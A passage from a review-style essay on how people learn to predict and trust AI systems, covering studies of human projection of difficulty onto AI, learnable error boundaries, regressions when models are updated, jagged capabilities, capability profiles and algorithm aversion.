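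All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about today's models. The human judgements should stay useful for longer, because respondents were judging an unnamed LLM and researchers can compare the same judgements with any newer model's answers. But Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalize differently as they learn more about LLMs, and recommend collecting new judgements over time.

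### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that part of this pattern arises because people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. They call this human projection.

Their model has two parts. In the first, people think of performance as a contest between a single ability and a single scale of difficulty, much as the designers of school tests do. The second part concerns where people get their idea of difficulty:

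perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The number λ is the degree to which people project human difficulty onto an AI. When λ is 0, people judge correctly what is hard for the AI, and when it is 1, they go entirely by what is hard for humans.

Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. She expects a strong chatbot to solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak one to solve 90% and 20%. If she updates her beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule, one observation has these effects:

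| What she sees | Chance that the chatbot is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| It solves an easy problem | 52% | 41% |
| It solves a hard problem | 75% | 50% |
| It fails a hard problem | 33% | 33% |
| It fails an easy problem | 9% | 24% |

When someone sees a chatbot solve an easy problem, she learns almost nothing about whether it can solve harder ones, but when it fails an easy problem, she is nearly certain that it can't. This is a sensible way to judge a student. It misleads her about the chatbot if she judges difficulty by what people find easy and the chatbot's failures are unrelated to that.

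To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which human difficulty didn't predict an AI's success. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average adult. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty.

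The researchers paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's success on a sample of these problems, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. For each 10-point increase in the percentage of people who fail a problem, expected success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's actual success hardly changed. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest.

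On average, people expected the AI to solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The slope for ChatGPT was half as steep as the slope for a person, at least partly because people have a higher opinion of the machine's mathematics. Someone with a high opinion of the solver has less reason to worry about hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux checked this by looking at the most optimistic tenth of the people who were predicting another human. Their slope was −0.35, close to the one for ChatGPT. People may therefore be projecting fully onto ChatGPT, though some of the difference could still come from projecting only partly.

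In another part of the experiment, participants saw the solver succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. As the theory predicts, successes on hard problems raised expectations more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. For ChatGPT, the first problem's difficulty mattered much more after a success than after a failure. The researchers' estimates imply that a success on a hard problem left predictions about 13 percentage points higher than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem left them only about 5 points lower than a failure on a hard one.

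Projecting human difficulty onto an unfamiliar AI is a reasonable first guess, and it would be a good one if the AI tended to fail where people fail. It becomes a problem when people stick to it after seeing evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that their result for ChatGPT 3.5 describes newer models.

### Sixty rounds with Morgan

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who projects fully will never settle on using AI for only some tasks. If a firm that projects fully gives an AI only its hard tasks and the AI beats the staff, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability. It then expects the AI to be better at the easy tasks too, and hands those over. If the AI does badly on the hard tasks, the firm stops using it altogether. Either way, the firm can't conclude that the AI is better than the staff at hard tasks and worse at easy ones.

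They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants went through 60 problems, half from each set, and chose each time whether to give the problem to a person or the AI. They saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they decided who should solve 10 more problems from each set. On average, the possible decisions would produce these results:

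| Final decision | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |

Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to another 58 as a "black box", without any human reference. They expected the humanlike version to encourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34% delegated everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black-box group, and 55% made the best decision, compared with 73%.

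These groups are small, and an earlier experiment with about 150 people per group gave a more mixed result. Fewer people gave everything to the black box in that experiment too, but the best decision was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in it hadn't realised which problems people found hard, so in the later, smaller experiment the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

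The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which could by itself make them less willing to give it everything. But the difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for those expectations. By the end, people in the Morgan group who thought the AI was good at one set tended to think it was good at the other. In the black-box group, the two beliefs had become unrelated, as one would expect if those participants had stopped thinking of the AI as having one general ability.

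### Mistakes that no person would make

People may also assume that the questions they find alike are alike for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey finds the closest match to a parent's question in a prepared list and shows the answer to that match, which staff have checked in advance. When Dewey makes a mistake, the answer is good but belongs to a different question from the one the parent asked.

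Suppose a parent asks the chatbot Dewey which brand of car seat to buy. Dewey might reply with advice on where in the car to install one, or with a comparison of baby food brands. Both replies are useless, but a person could plausibly make the first mistake and is unlikely to make the second. The researchers took replies from real conversations and picked pairs that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones, which were either both reasonable or both unreasonable.

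People's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% more. When they could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Over the following three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (roughly 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (roughly 15) used Dewey.

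Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as an error, because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful and a bizarre mismatch is weaker evidence against a matching program than it would be against a human adviser. But the participants couldn't know how Dewey worked and had only five conversations to go on, so it is hard to call their caution unreasonable. It may still have been unhelpful, because people seem to lose the most trust over the mistakes that are least likely to fool them. A parent who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will notice the mistake at once.

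### When errors on easy tasks made little difference

If people project, they should be less willing to use an AI that fails at easy tasks than one that fails equally often at hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and found no significant difference.

The AI in the experiment drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched it attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. The researchers controlled which attempts failed, so the result doesn't depend on the abilities of any particular model. Each participant saw one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a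 random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the AI. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

People bid less after more errors, an average of $0.27 after one, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It made little difference whether the errors were on easy diagrams (an average bid of $0.23) or hard ones ($0.25). The estimated difference of about one cent was well within the range of chance.

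Anthis and colleagues suggest that two things affect how people react to jagged capabilities. One is alignment, meaning how well the AI's pattern of successes and failures fits what the user expected. The other is clarity, or how sure the user is of that pattern. A calculator's abilities are very different from a person's, since it is superb at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people know what it can do. In the diagram experiment, people didn't expect errors on simple diagrams, but they could spot that pattern about as easily as a pattern of errors on complex ones. If people care most about clarity, it makes sense that the two groups bid about the same.

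This explanation is plausible, but Anthis and colleagues didn't vary clarity, so they haven't tested it. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. The next section covers what makes a pattern of errors easy to learn.

The effect may be real but small. Dreyfuss and Raux found only a modest difference between easy and hard failures, and the diagram experiment varied only the failures. Anthis and colleagues designed it to detect a gap of about five cents. Given the uncertainty in their estimate, errors on easy diagrams could have lowered bids by up to about three cents more than errors on hard ones, which is as much as the effect of two additional errors.

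Averaging may also have hidden changes in people's beliefs. Someone who has seen the AI fail on simple diagrams and succeed on complex ones might bid less for the simple ones and more for the complex ones, leaving the average unchanged. Dreyfuss and Raux asked only about hard problems after showing a success or failure, so opposite changes for easy and hard problems could not cancel out.

The participants also had different amounts of evidence. In the mathematics experiment, they saw one result and had to guess the rest, so they could easily rely on assumptions about the AI's general ability. In the diagram experiment, they had less need for assumptions because they saw ten results and a summary, which showed how often the AI failed and on which diagrams.

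Finally, errors can affect people's beliefs about AI differently from their bids. People who saw errors on easy diagrams did rate AI as less useful to them on a questionnaire after the task than they had before it. And among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this difference in bids only in a follow-up analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, projection may be strongest in people who have heard the least about AI, and may fade as more people learn that a system can be very good at some tasks and very bad at others.

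### One ability or several

Projection depends on people seeing an AI as having something like one general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) measured how far people see AI this way. It used item response theory, the statistical method behind many school tests, in which a person's expected score depends on their ability minus the difficulty of the questions. The study applied this method to participants' predictions of someone else's score, to estimate how able each participant thought the other party was and how hard they thought the questions were for it.

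The 203 participants answered 16 sets of trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers had chosen language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic. Participants who received no feedback still expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for another person.

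A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted people's predictions better than one with a single ability, so people believe that an AI has strengths and weaknesses. But they expected its abilities to be much more strongly correlated than another person's, even when feedback showed them how it had done on each topic. After the first round of feedback, a group working with a low-scoring AI lowered their estimates for all four topics, although they had been underestimating it on mathematics and video games.

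This seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that, for most pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one doesn't change people's beliefs about how it will do on the other. If people see an AI as one general intelligence, any answer should affect what they expect of every other. But a single answer is weak evidence, and respondents may not bother to adjust their estimate for it, whereas a score on 12 questions is harder to ignore. Vafa and colleagues also drew on 79 tasks, many of which have nothing obvious in common, while Kelly and colleagues used four kinds of quiz question. Vafa and colleagues asked only about LLMs, so their data can't be used to tell whether people generalize more about an AI than about a person.

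Kelly and colleagues' other main result was that when participants thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions, they lowered their estimate for another person but hardly changed it for the AI. This fits poorly with the theory of projection, because if people assumed that an AI struggles where they do, both estimates should have fallen. Dreyfuss and Raux also found a weaker link for AI than for people, so the experiments differ mainly in how weak it was. Trivia may be a special case, because a fact that few people know may not seem hard for a machine trained on huge amounts of text, while a long mathematics problem looks hard for anyone who has to work through it. How much people project may therefore depend on whether they think a task calls for knowledge or for reasoning.

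### Machine, tool or companion

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with Morgan suggests that presenting an AI as humanlike encourages people to generalize about it as they would about a person, but this doesn't imply that they trust it more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed three groups different short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video.

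In the first of their two experiments, 470 people then rated how far LLMs possess 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, averaging 5.0 on a seven-point scale, against about 4.5 in the other groups. They also rated emotional capacities higher, though these ratings were low in every group. But people trusted what LLMs say most after the tool video, at 4.8, and least after the companion video, at 4.3. So people may attribute more mental capacities to a system and still trust its answers less.

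Chen and colleagues ran the second experiment in August 2025, with 604 people who answered factual questions with the help of replies from GPT-4o. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on replies that contradicted themselves. A reminder of how LLMs produce text may have made them read more critically, which fits with the better decisions of the black-box group in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict which questions an LLM would get wrong, so their results can't show whether the companion video made people project human difficulty onto LLMs.

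In ordinary use, people may blame themselves when an AI gives a wrong answer, whereas all of these experiments assume that they count it against the AI. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot, which was new to them, to look up health information and plan a day out. The participants had ideas from other chatbots about how to phrase a request, and these often contradicted each other. Some wrote long, detailed prompts because they thought these produced detailed answers, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot would miss things in longer ones. When Copilot didn't find what they wanted, they frequently decided they had asked badly.

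Sometimes they may have been right, since the wording of a question can change an LLM's answer. But a user who blames every failure on the prompt has no reason to expect less of the AI next time. If the father gets a muddled reply about his child's dose and concludes that he should have phrased the question better, he will rephrase it and ask again, trusting the chatbot as much as before.

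## What makes an AI's failures easy or hard to predict?

A user who trusts an AI less after every mistake may still be unable to predict the next one. The difficulty comes partly from the user, who may assume that an AI struggles where humans do, and partly from the pattern of the AI's mistakes. The father would soon notice if his chatbot got every question about children's doses wrong and every question about adults' doses right. But if its mistakes depended on a combination of drug, age and phrasing, he might use it for years without working out the pattern.

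*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Some boundaries are simpler to state than others. For example, a model that fails only on older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that also fails on younger patients with low blood pressure.

Errors can also be consistent or random. A model's errors are consistent if, for example, it always fails on older patients with high blood pressure and never on anyone else. They become more random as it succeeds on more of those patients or fails on more of the others. Some errors seem random only because the user lacks information. If the errors depend on a test result that the doctor can't see, the model may succeed with one patient and fail with another who looks the same to her.

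### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Bansal and colleagues tested which boundaries people can learn by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play a game. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes came down an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The player could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

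Players did learn, though not smoothly. In one game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those, and made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to realise that the colour didn't matter.

Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when he failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. The evidence is less clear on whether a single kind of failure is easier to learn when fewer features define it. In this experiment, scores rose as the researchers added features to the definition, but in related work the same group reports that failures defined by fewer features are easier to learn.

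Players improved more slowly when Marvin made random errors inside the boundary. When Marvin also made errors outside it, 15% of the time, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may be part of the reason. When Marvin was always right outside the boundary, accepting an answer there earned 4 cents. With 15% errors, it earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even players who had learned the boundary had little reason to accept.

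Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were.

### When the less accurate system wins

With the same payoffs, a less accurate AI might produce a better result. Suppose a batch of 100 objects includes 20 blue squares, six of them small, and 20 red circles, six of them large. System A is wrong about all the blue squares and nothing else, so it is 80% accurate. System B is wrong only about the small blue squares and the large red circles, so it is 88% accurate.

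| System | What the player rejects | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 80 | 20 | 0¢ |
| A | Blue squares | 80 | 0 | 320¢ |
| B | Nothing | 88 | 12 | 160¢ |
| B | Small blue squares | 88 | 6 | 256¢ |
| B | All blue squares and red circles | 60 | 0 | 240¢ |
| B | Small blue squares and large red circles | 88 | 0 | 352¢ |

A player who has fully learned A's simple boundary earns more than a player who has learned only half of B's or who rejects too much to avoid B's errors. But players do better with B if they learn its whole boundary or if they learn nothing about either system. A simple boundary therefore helps most when people have enough experience to learn it but not enough to learn a complex one.

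In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked whether developers should train an AI for the team's results instead of its own accuracy. They modelled a user who sees the AI's confidence and either accepts its answer or solves the problem alone. In their main example, a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Solving the problem alone always gives the right answer but deducts half a point, so it earns 0.5. Accepting an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which reaches 0.5 when p is 75%.

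A user might ignore the AI's answers on cases where its accuracy is below 75%. If the developer then raises its accuracy on hard cases from 55% to 70%, its benchmark score improves, but the user still solves those cases alone. The user and the AI together would gain more if the developer gave up some accuracy on the hard cases to raise accuracy on other cases above 75%.

Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) to maximise the expected payoff of the classifier and its user as a team. On artificial data built to illustrate the idea, this lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the actual payoff fell. On two of them it fell to 0.5, what the user would get by solving every case alone. The retraining had apparently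 left those classifiers' confidence so low that a rational user would never accept their answers.

A more thorough search on simplified versions of the real data found classifiers that improved the payoff in two of the four cases, by less than 0.01. So the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but the only large gains were on artificial data, and the users were simulated.

### Luring the enemy away

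Once people know where an AI fails, they may be able to keep it out of those situations. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment from a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five marines, and could control both groups or hand one to an AI.

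The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. Under certain conditions, its marines would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. One version did this whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

The players then received explanations of what had driven the AI's actions in recorded games. Afterwards, they were better at choosing when to use it and scored higher. Many also used their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI wouldn't fail. Similarly, someone who knows that a chatbot misreads photographs of tables can type out the figures instead.

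Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement before the explanations. Players often gave the AI human motives, saying, for example, that it was scared of the big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way.

The evidence is limited. Players received the explanations after they had practised with the AI, so some of the gain may come from more practice. Druce and colleagues also helped develop the explanations they tested, and this account of the experiment omits the number of players and the size of the effects.

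An explanation can't give users a simple error boundary if the system doesn't have one, even a strange one like the rule about odd numbers of marines. The same team had earlier trained an AI to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player moves around a board avoiding enemies. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly. But when the researchers removed enemies, marked part of the board as already visited or moved the player to another spot, its score collapsed. They concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule.

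### When an update moves the boundary

What a user has learned about an AI's errors may stop being true when the developer updates the AI. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will have to return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

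An update is compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. Developers can't track what each user believes, so they can instead aim for a version that is right wherever the old one was. Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to this standard:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

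Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients and has learned to catch all five of the old version's errors. The new version makes only two, but both are on elderly patients, so she accepts them. She goes from no mistakes to two, although the update's compatibility score is 93 ÷ 95, or about 98%. The score counts all new errors equally, whether or not the user would have checked them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in the game with Marvin. After 75 of 150 rounds, they raised his accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the updated Marvin made errors only on kinds of objects he had already got wrong. If he had been wrong about blue squares, for example, he might now be wrong only about small blue squares. This improved the team's results. Another group's update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, and that group did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at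 80%. The group's results later stabilised as players learned which objects he now got wrong.

Developers can train a new version for compatibility with the old one by giving extra weight to errors the old version didn't make. If L is the usual training penalty for an error, Bansal and colleagues raise it to (1 + λ) × L when the old version got that case right. With λ at 0, the developer trains for accuracy alone, and a higher λ makes the new version keep more of the old one's correct answers. In tests on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to the maximum reduced accuracy more.

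Updates to LLMs also introduce new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small models with published weights. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125, depending on the model, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. In another test, the older of two Qwen models correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while the newer one answered "howler monkey".

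Sheng and Lu tried to predict these new errors from the models' confidence and from differences between the two versions' outputs and internal states. No single signal worked best across tasks and updates. Ordinary users have less information, since they usually can't run both versions side by side or inspect their internal states.

More recent commercial models show the same instability. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares how successive versions of several LLMs and human assessors graded the relevance of passages to search queries. With one fixed prompt and one set of queries, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade 56% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 36%. With a different grading method, GPT-5 mini did better, matching 45% of the time compared with 39% for GPT-4o mini.

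A newer model with a higher average can also fail where the older one succeeded. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. Repeated runs of other Gemini models gave almost the same averages, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger changes. Some of the changes may reflect stricter or looser grading rather than a loss of ability, but a user who had learned how the old version graded would still predict some of the new grades wrongly.

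Updates may most disrupt behaviour that users never explicitly asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tracked GPT-4o and Llama 3 through updates released in 2024 and found that results got worse in 22.9% of the cases examined. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out as for those it stated. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim, a change that would have come without warning to users who had come to expect skimmable answers without asking for them.

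These comparisons measured the models, not their users, so they show that people's predictions can go out of date but not how often this leads to bad decisions.

### Why a high average may not help

LLMs remain "jagged", or unevenly capable, even as they improve. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why such a system can be hard to use even when its average quality is high. In the model, users know how good the AI is overall, but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them.

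In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error on a task is:

error = distance to the known point on the left × distance to the known point on the right ÷ length of the gap

The error is zero at a known point and largest midway between two neighboring known points. Averaged over the gap between them, it is one-sixth of the gap's length. Using the AI is worth 1 − error ÷ q, where q is how much error the user can tolerate, and not using it is worth 0. q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot.

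Gans compares the AI to a bridge in which 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre spans. An engineer would calculate an average span of 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but reject it based on the average they experience.

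In the model, this user has a q of 1. The average error is about 0.33 on short spans and 1.33 on long ones, so using the AI for everything is worth −0.13 per task. If the user could see which span each task fell on, they could use the AI only on the short ones, which would be worth 0.2 × 0.67 = +0.13 per task without any improvement to the AI.

Improving the AI by adding known points also helps. Doubling their number shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres and lowers the experienced average to 3.4 metres, so the user can rely on the AI everywhere. But someone with a q of 0.5, who can tolerate an average of at most 3 metres, still can't. The longer spans are four times as long as the short ones, so they still make up 80% of the distance users travel.

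The inspection paradox matters less if benchmarks resemble real use. The engineer's average is misleading because it counts each span once, however many tasks fall on it. A benchmark that sampled tasks in proportion to how often users encounter them would give long spans their full weight. Users would still need the local knowledge Gans describes, because even a perfectly representative average doesn't show which of their tasks fall on a long span. Gans argues that learning this from experience is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

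### Measuring abilities instead of averages

Researchers can give users some of this local knowledge by measuring what an AI can do and comparing it with what a task requires. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) liken this to the high jump in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. Knowing only that she has cleared 85% of her jumps tells us much less, because we don't know how high the bar was.

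Prunty and colleagues built on ADeLe, a method for labelling benchmark questions by the abilities they demand. They chose 18 abilities, such as kinds of memory, planning and spatial understanding, and had an LLM follow written criteria to rate how much of each a question requires, from 0 to 5. They then estimated the level of demand at which each of six AI systems starts to fail. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was for their work.

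This separation makes the method easier to maintain. Job demands change more slowly than the AI does, so when a developer releases a new version, researchers can profile it without questioning employees again. Employees also answer questions about their own work, which they know well, rather than about what an AI can do.

But the employees rated how important each ability was, not what level of it their work required. Suppose a surveyor's report depends mostly on writing and partly on judging distances in photographs, and an AI scores 5 for writing and 1 for spatial understanding. If writing counts for 80% of the overall score, the AI gets 4.2 out of 5, yet it may still get every distance wrong. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't test whether an AI meets a minimum requirement, and recommend using them to choose tasks for a trial. Even with a good profile, which an employer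 could use to decide which kinds of work to try, the person reading a particular answer would still have to judge whether it was right.

### Published rules of behaviour

Capability profiles describe what an AI can do, but users may also want to predict what it will choose to do, such as whether it will refuse a request or follow a company's instructions over their own. Some developers publish documents describing how they intend their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the sources of a model's instructions, so readers can work out which instructions should prevail in a conflict. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for the Claude models that firm rules make behaviour more predictable, but it relies mainly on the model's judgement and keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes matters.

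These documents help users predict a model's behavior only as far as the model follows them. They state the contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, but a user also needs evidence that the system upholds it. They help less with predicting mistakes of knowledge. A developer can specify that a model should be honest about drug doses, but the model can still get a dose wrong.

Even if a model follows a document perfectly, the document is useful to people only if it improves their predictions. Some evidence suggests that written descriptions can help. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people work with an AI teammate on a simulated surveillance mission. Those who had first read about the AI or trained with it developed sophisticated strategies sooner than those who had done neither. The most valuable information covered how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker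 than a person. This information is much more specific than a general statement of how a model should behave.

### What predictability costs

Anthropic's preference for judgement over rules reflects a broader concern that making an AI predictable may make it less capable. A predictable rule can give a bad result in a situation its writers didn't foresee. Similarly, an AI that is wrong about all blue squares is easier to understand than one that is wrong about only some of them, but it gives fewer right answers.

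Whether this is worth it depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In the two-system example, a player who catches half of System B's errors earns 352 cents minus six times that penalty. A player who has learned System A's boundary earns 320 cents. System B is therefore better when the penalty is less than about 5.3 cents, which is a third more than a right answer earns.

Developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and predictability when they update a model. Bansal and colleagues made updates more compatible while losing little accuracy, at least up to a point, although they worked with small classifiers and the result may not hold for LLMs. An update can also reduce both. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini under the first of Yu and colleagues' prompts, its grades differed from the old model's and were less accurate.

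Simple error boundaries and consistent errors both make failures easier to predict, but Bansal and colleagues note that simplifying a boundary may make the errors around it more random. For example, a developer could warn users that a chatbot is unreliable on children's doses. The warning is easy to remember, but if the chatbot gets the doses of most common medicines right, many users will see it succeed and stop believing the warning.

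## How does trust change with experience?

People's trust in an AI changes as they use it, and they weigh warnings about it against what they see for themselves. Two well-known findings about this seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it predicts better than people do, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

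The two experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues let people see a forecasting algorithm perform, including its mistakes, before they chose between its forecasts and a human's. Logg and colleagues gave people advice from a source they had never seen perform, and varied only the source's label. The same person could easily show both tendencies, expecting a lot from an unfamiliar algorithm and then losing trust in it after its first mistakes.

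People don't seem to have one fixed attitude to algorithms. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, note that people's preference for algorithms is weaker when the alternative is their own judgement than when it is another expert. They also cite an experiment in which people distrusted a program that recommended jokes, although it was better than people at predicting what others would find funny. In a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could slightly adjust its forecasts.

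### Counting successes and failures

A simple model helps to separate what people expect at the start from how they react to mistakes. Suppose a user keeps a count of an AI's successes, *a*, and its failures, *b*. In statistics, a Beta distribution can describe what this user believes about the AI's accuracy, and its average is:

expected accuracy = a ÷ (a + b)

Each success adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The starting values can represent the product's reputation or experience with similar products. Few people count like this, so the model is only an illustration, but we can compare real behaviour with it.

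Someone who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 expects the AI to be right 80% of the time. After three failures, b is 5 and they expect 8 ÷ 13, or 62%. If they count each failure double, b is 8 and they expect 50%. Someone who starts with a = 80 and b = 20 also expects 80%, but the same three failures lower this only to 78%, because their initial expectation rests on much more evidence or a much firmer prejudice.

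Trust takes longer to recover than to fall. After three failures, the first user needs 12 successes in a row to get back to 80%, or 24 if failures count double. Double counting also makes the user underestimate the AI in the long run. If the AI is right 80% of the time, every ten tasks add an average of 8 to *a* and 4 to *b*, so the user's expectation moves towards 8 ÷ 12, or 67%.

In this model, algorithm appreciation is a high starting level of trust, and algorithm aversion is the extra weight people give to failures. There is some evidence for the extra weight. Yin and colleagues cite an experiment by Kun Yu and others in which people used an automated system to help find faulty items on a simulated production line. The system's failures affected their trust more than its successes did.

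### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues tested how people combine a claim about an AI's accuracy with the accuracy they observe. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each case, people answered once before seeing a machine learning model's prediction and again afterward. The researchers told some people that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave the rest no figure. After 20 cases, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. They then judged 20 more.

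Every group saw the same predictions, but before they saw the scores, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. The stated accuracy had a much smaller effect after people saw the scores. It explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer in the first half, and just over 1% in the second.

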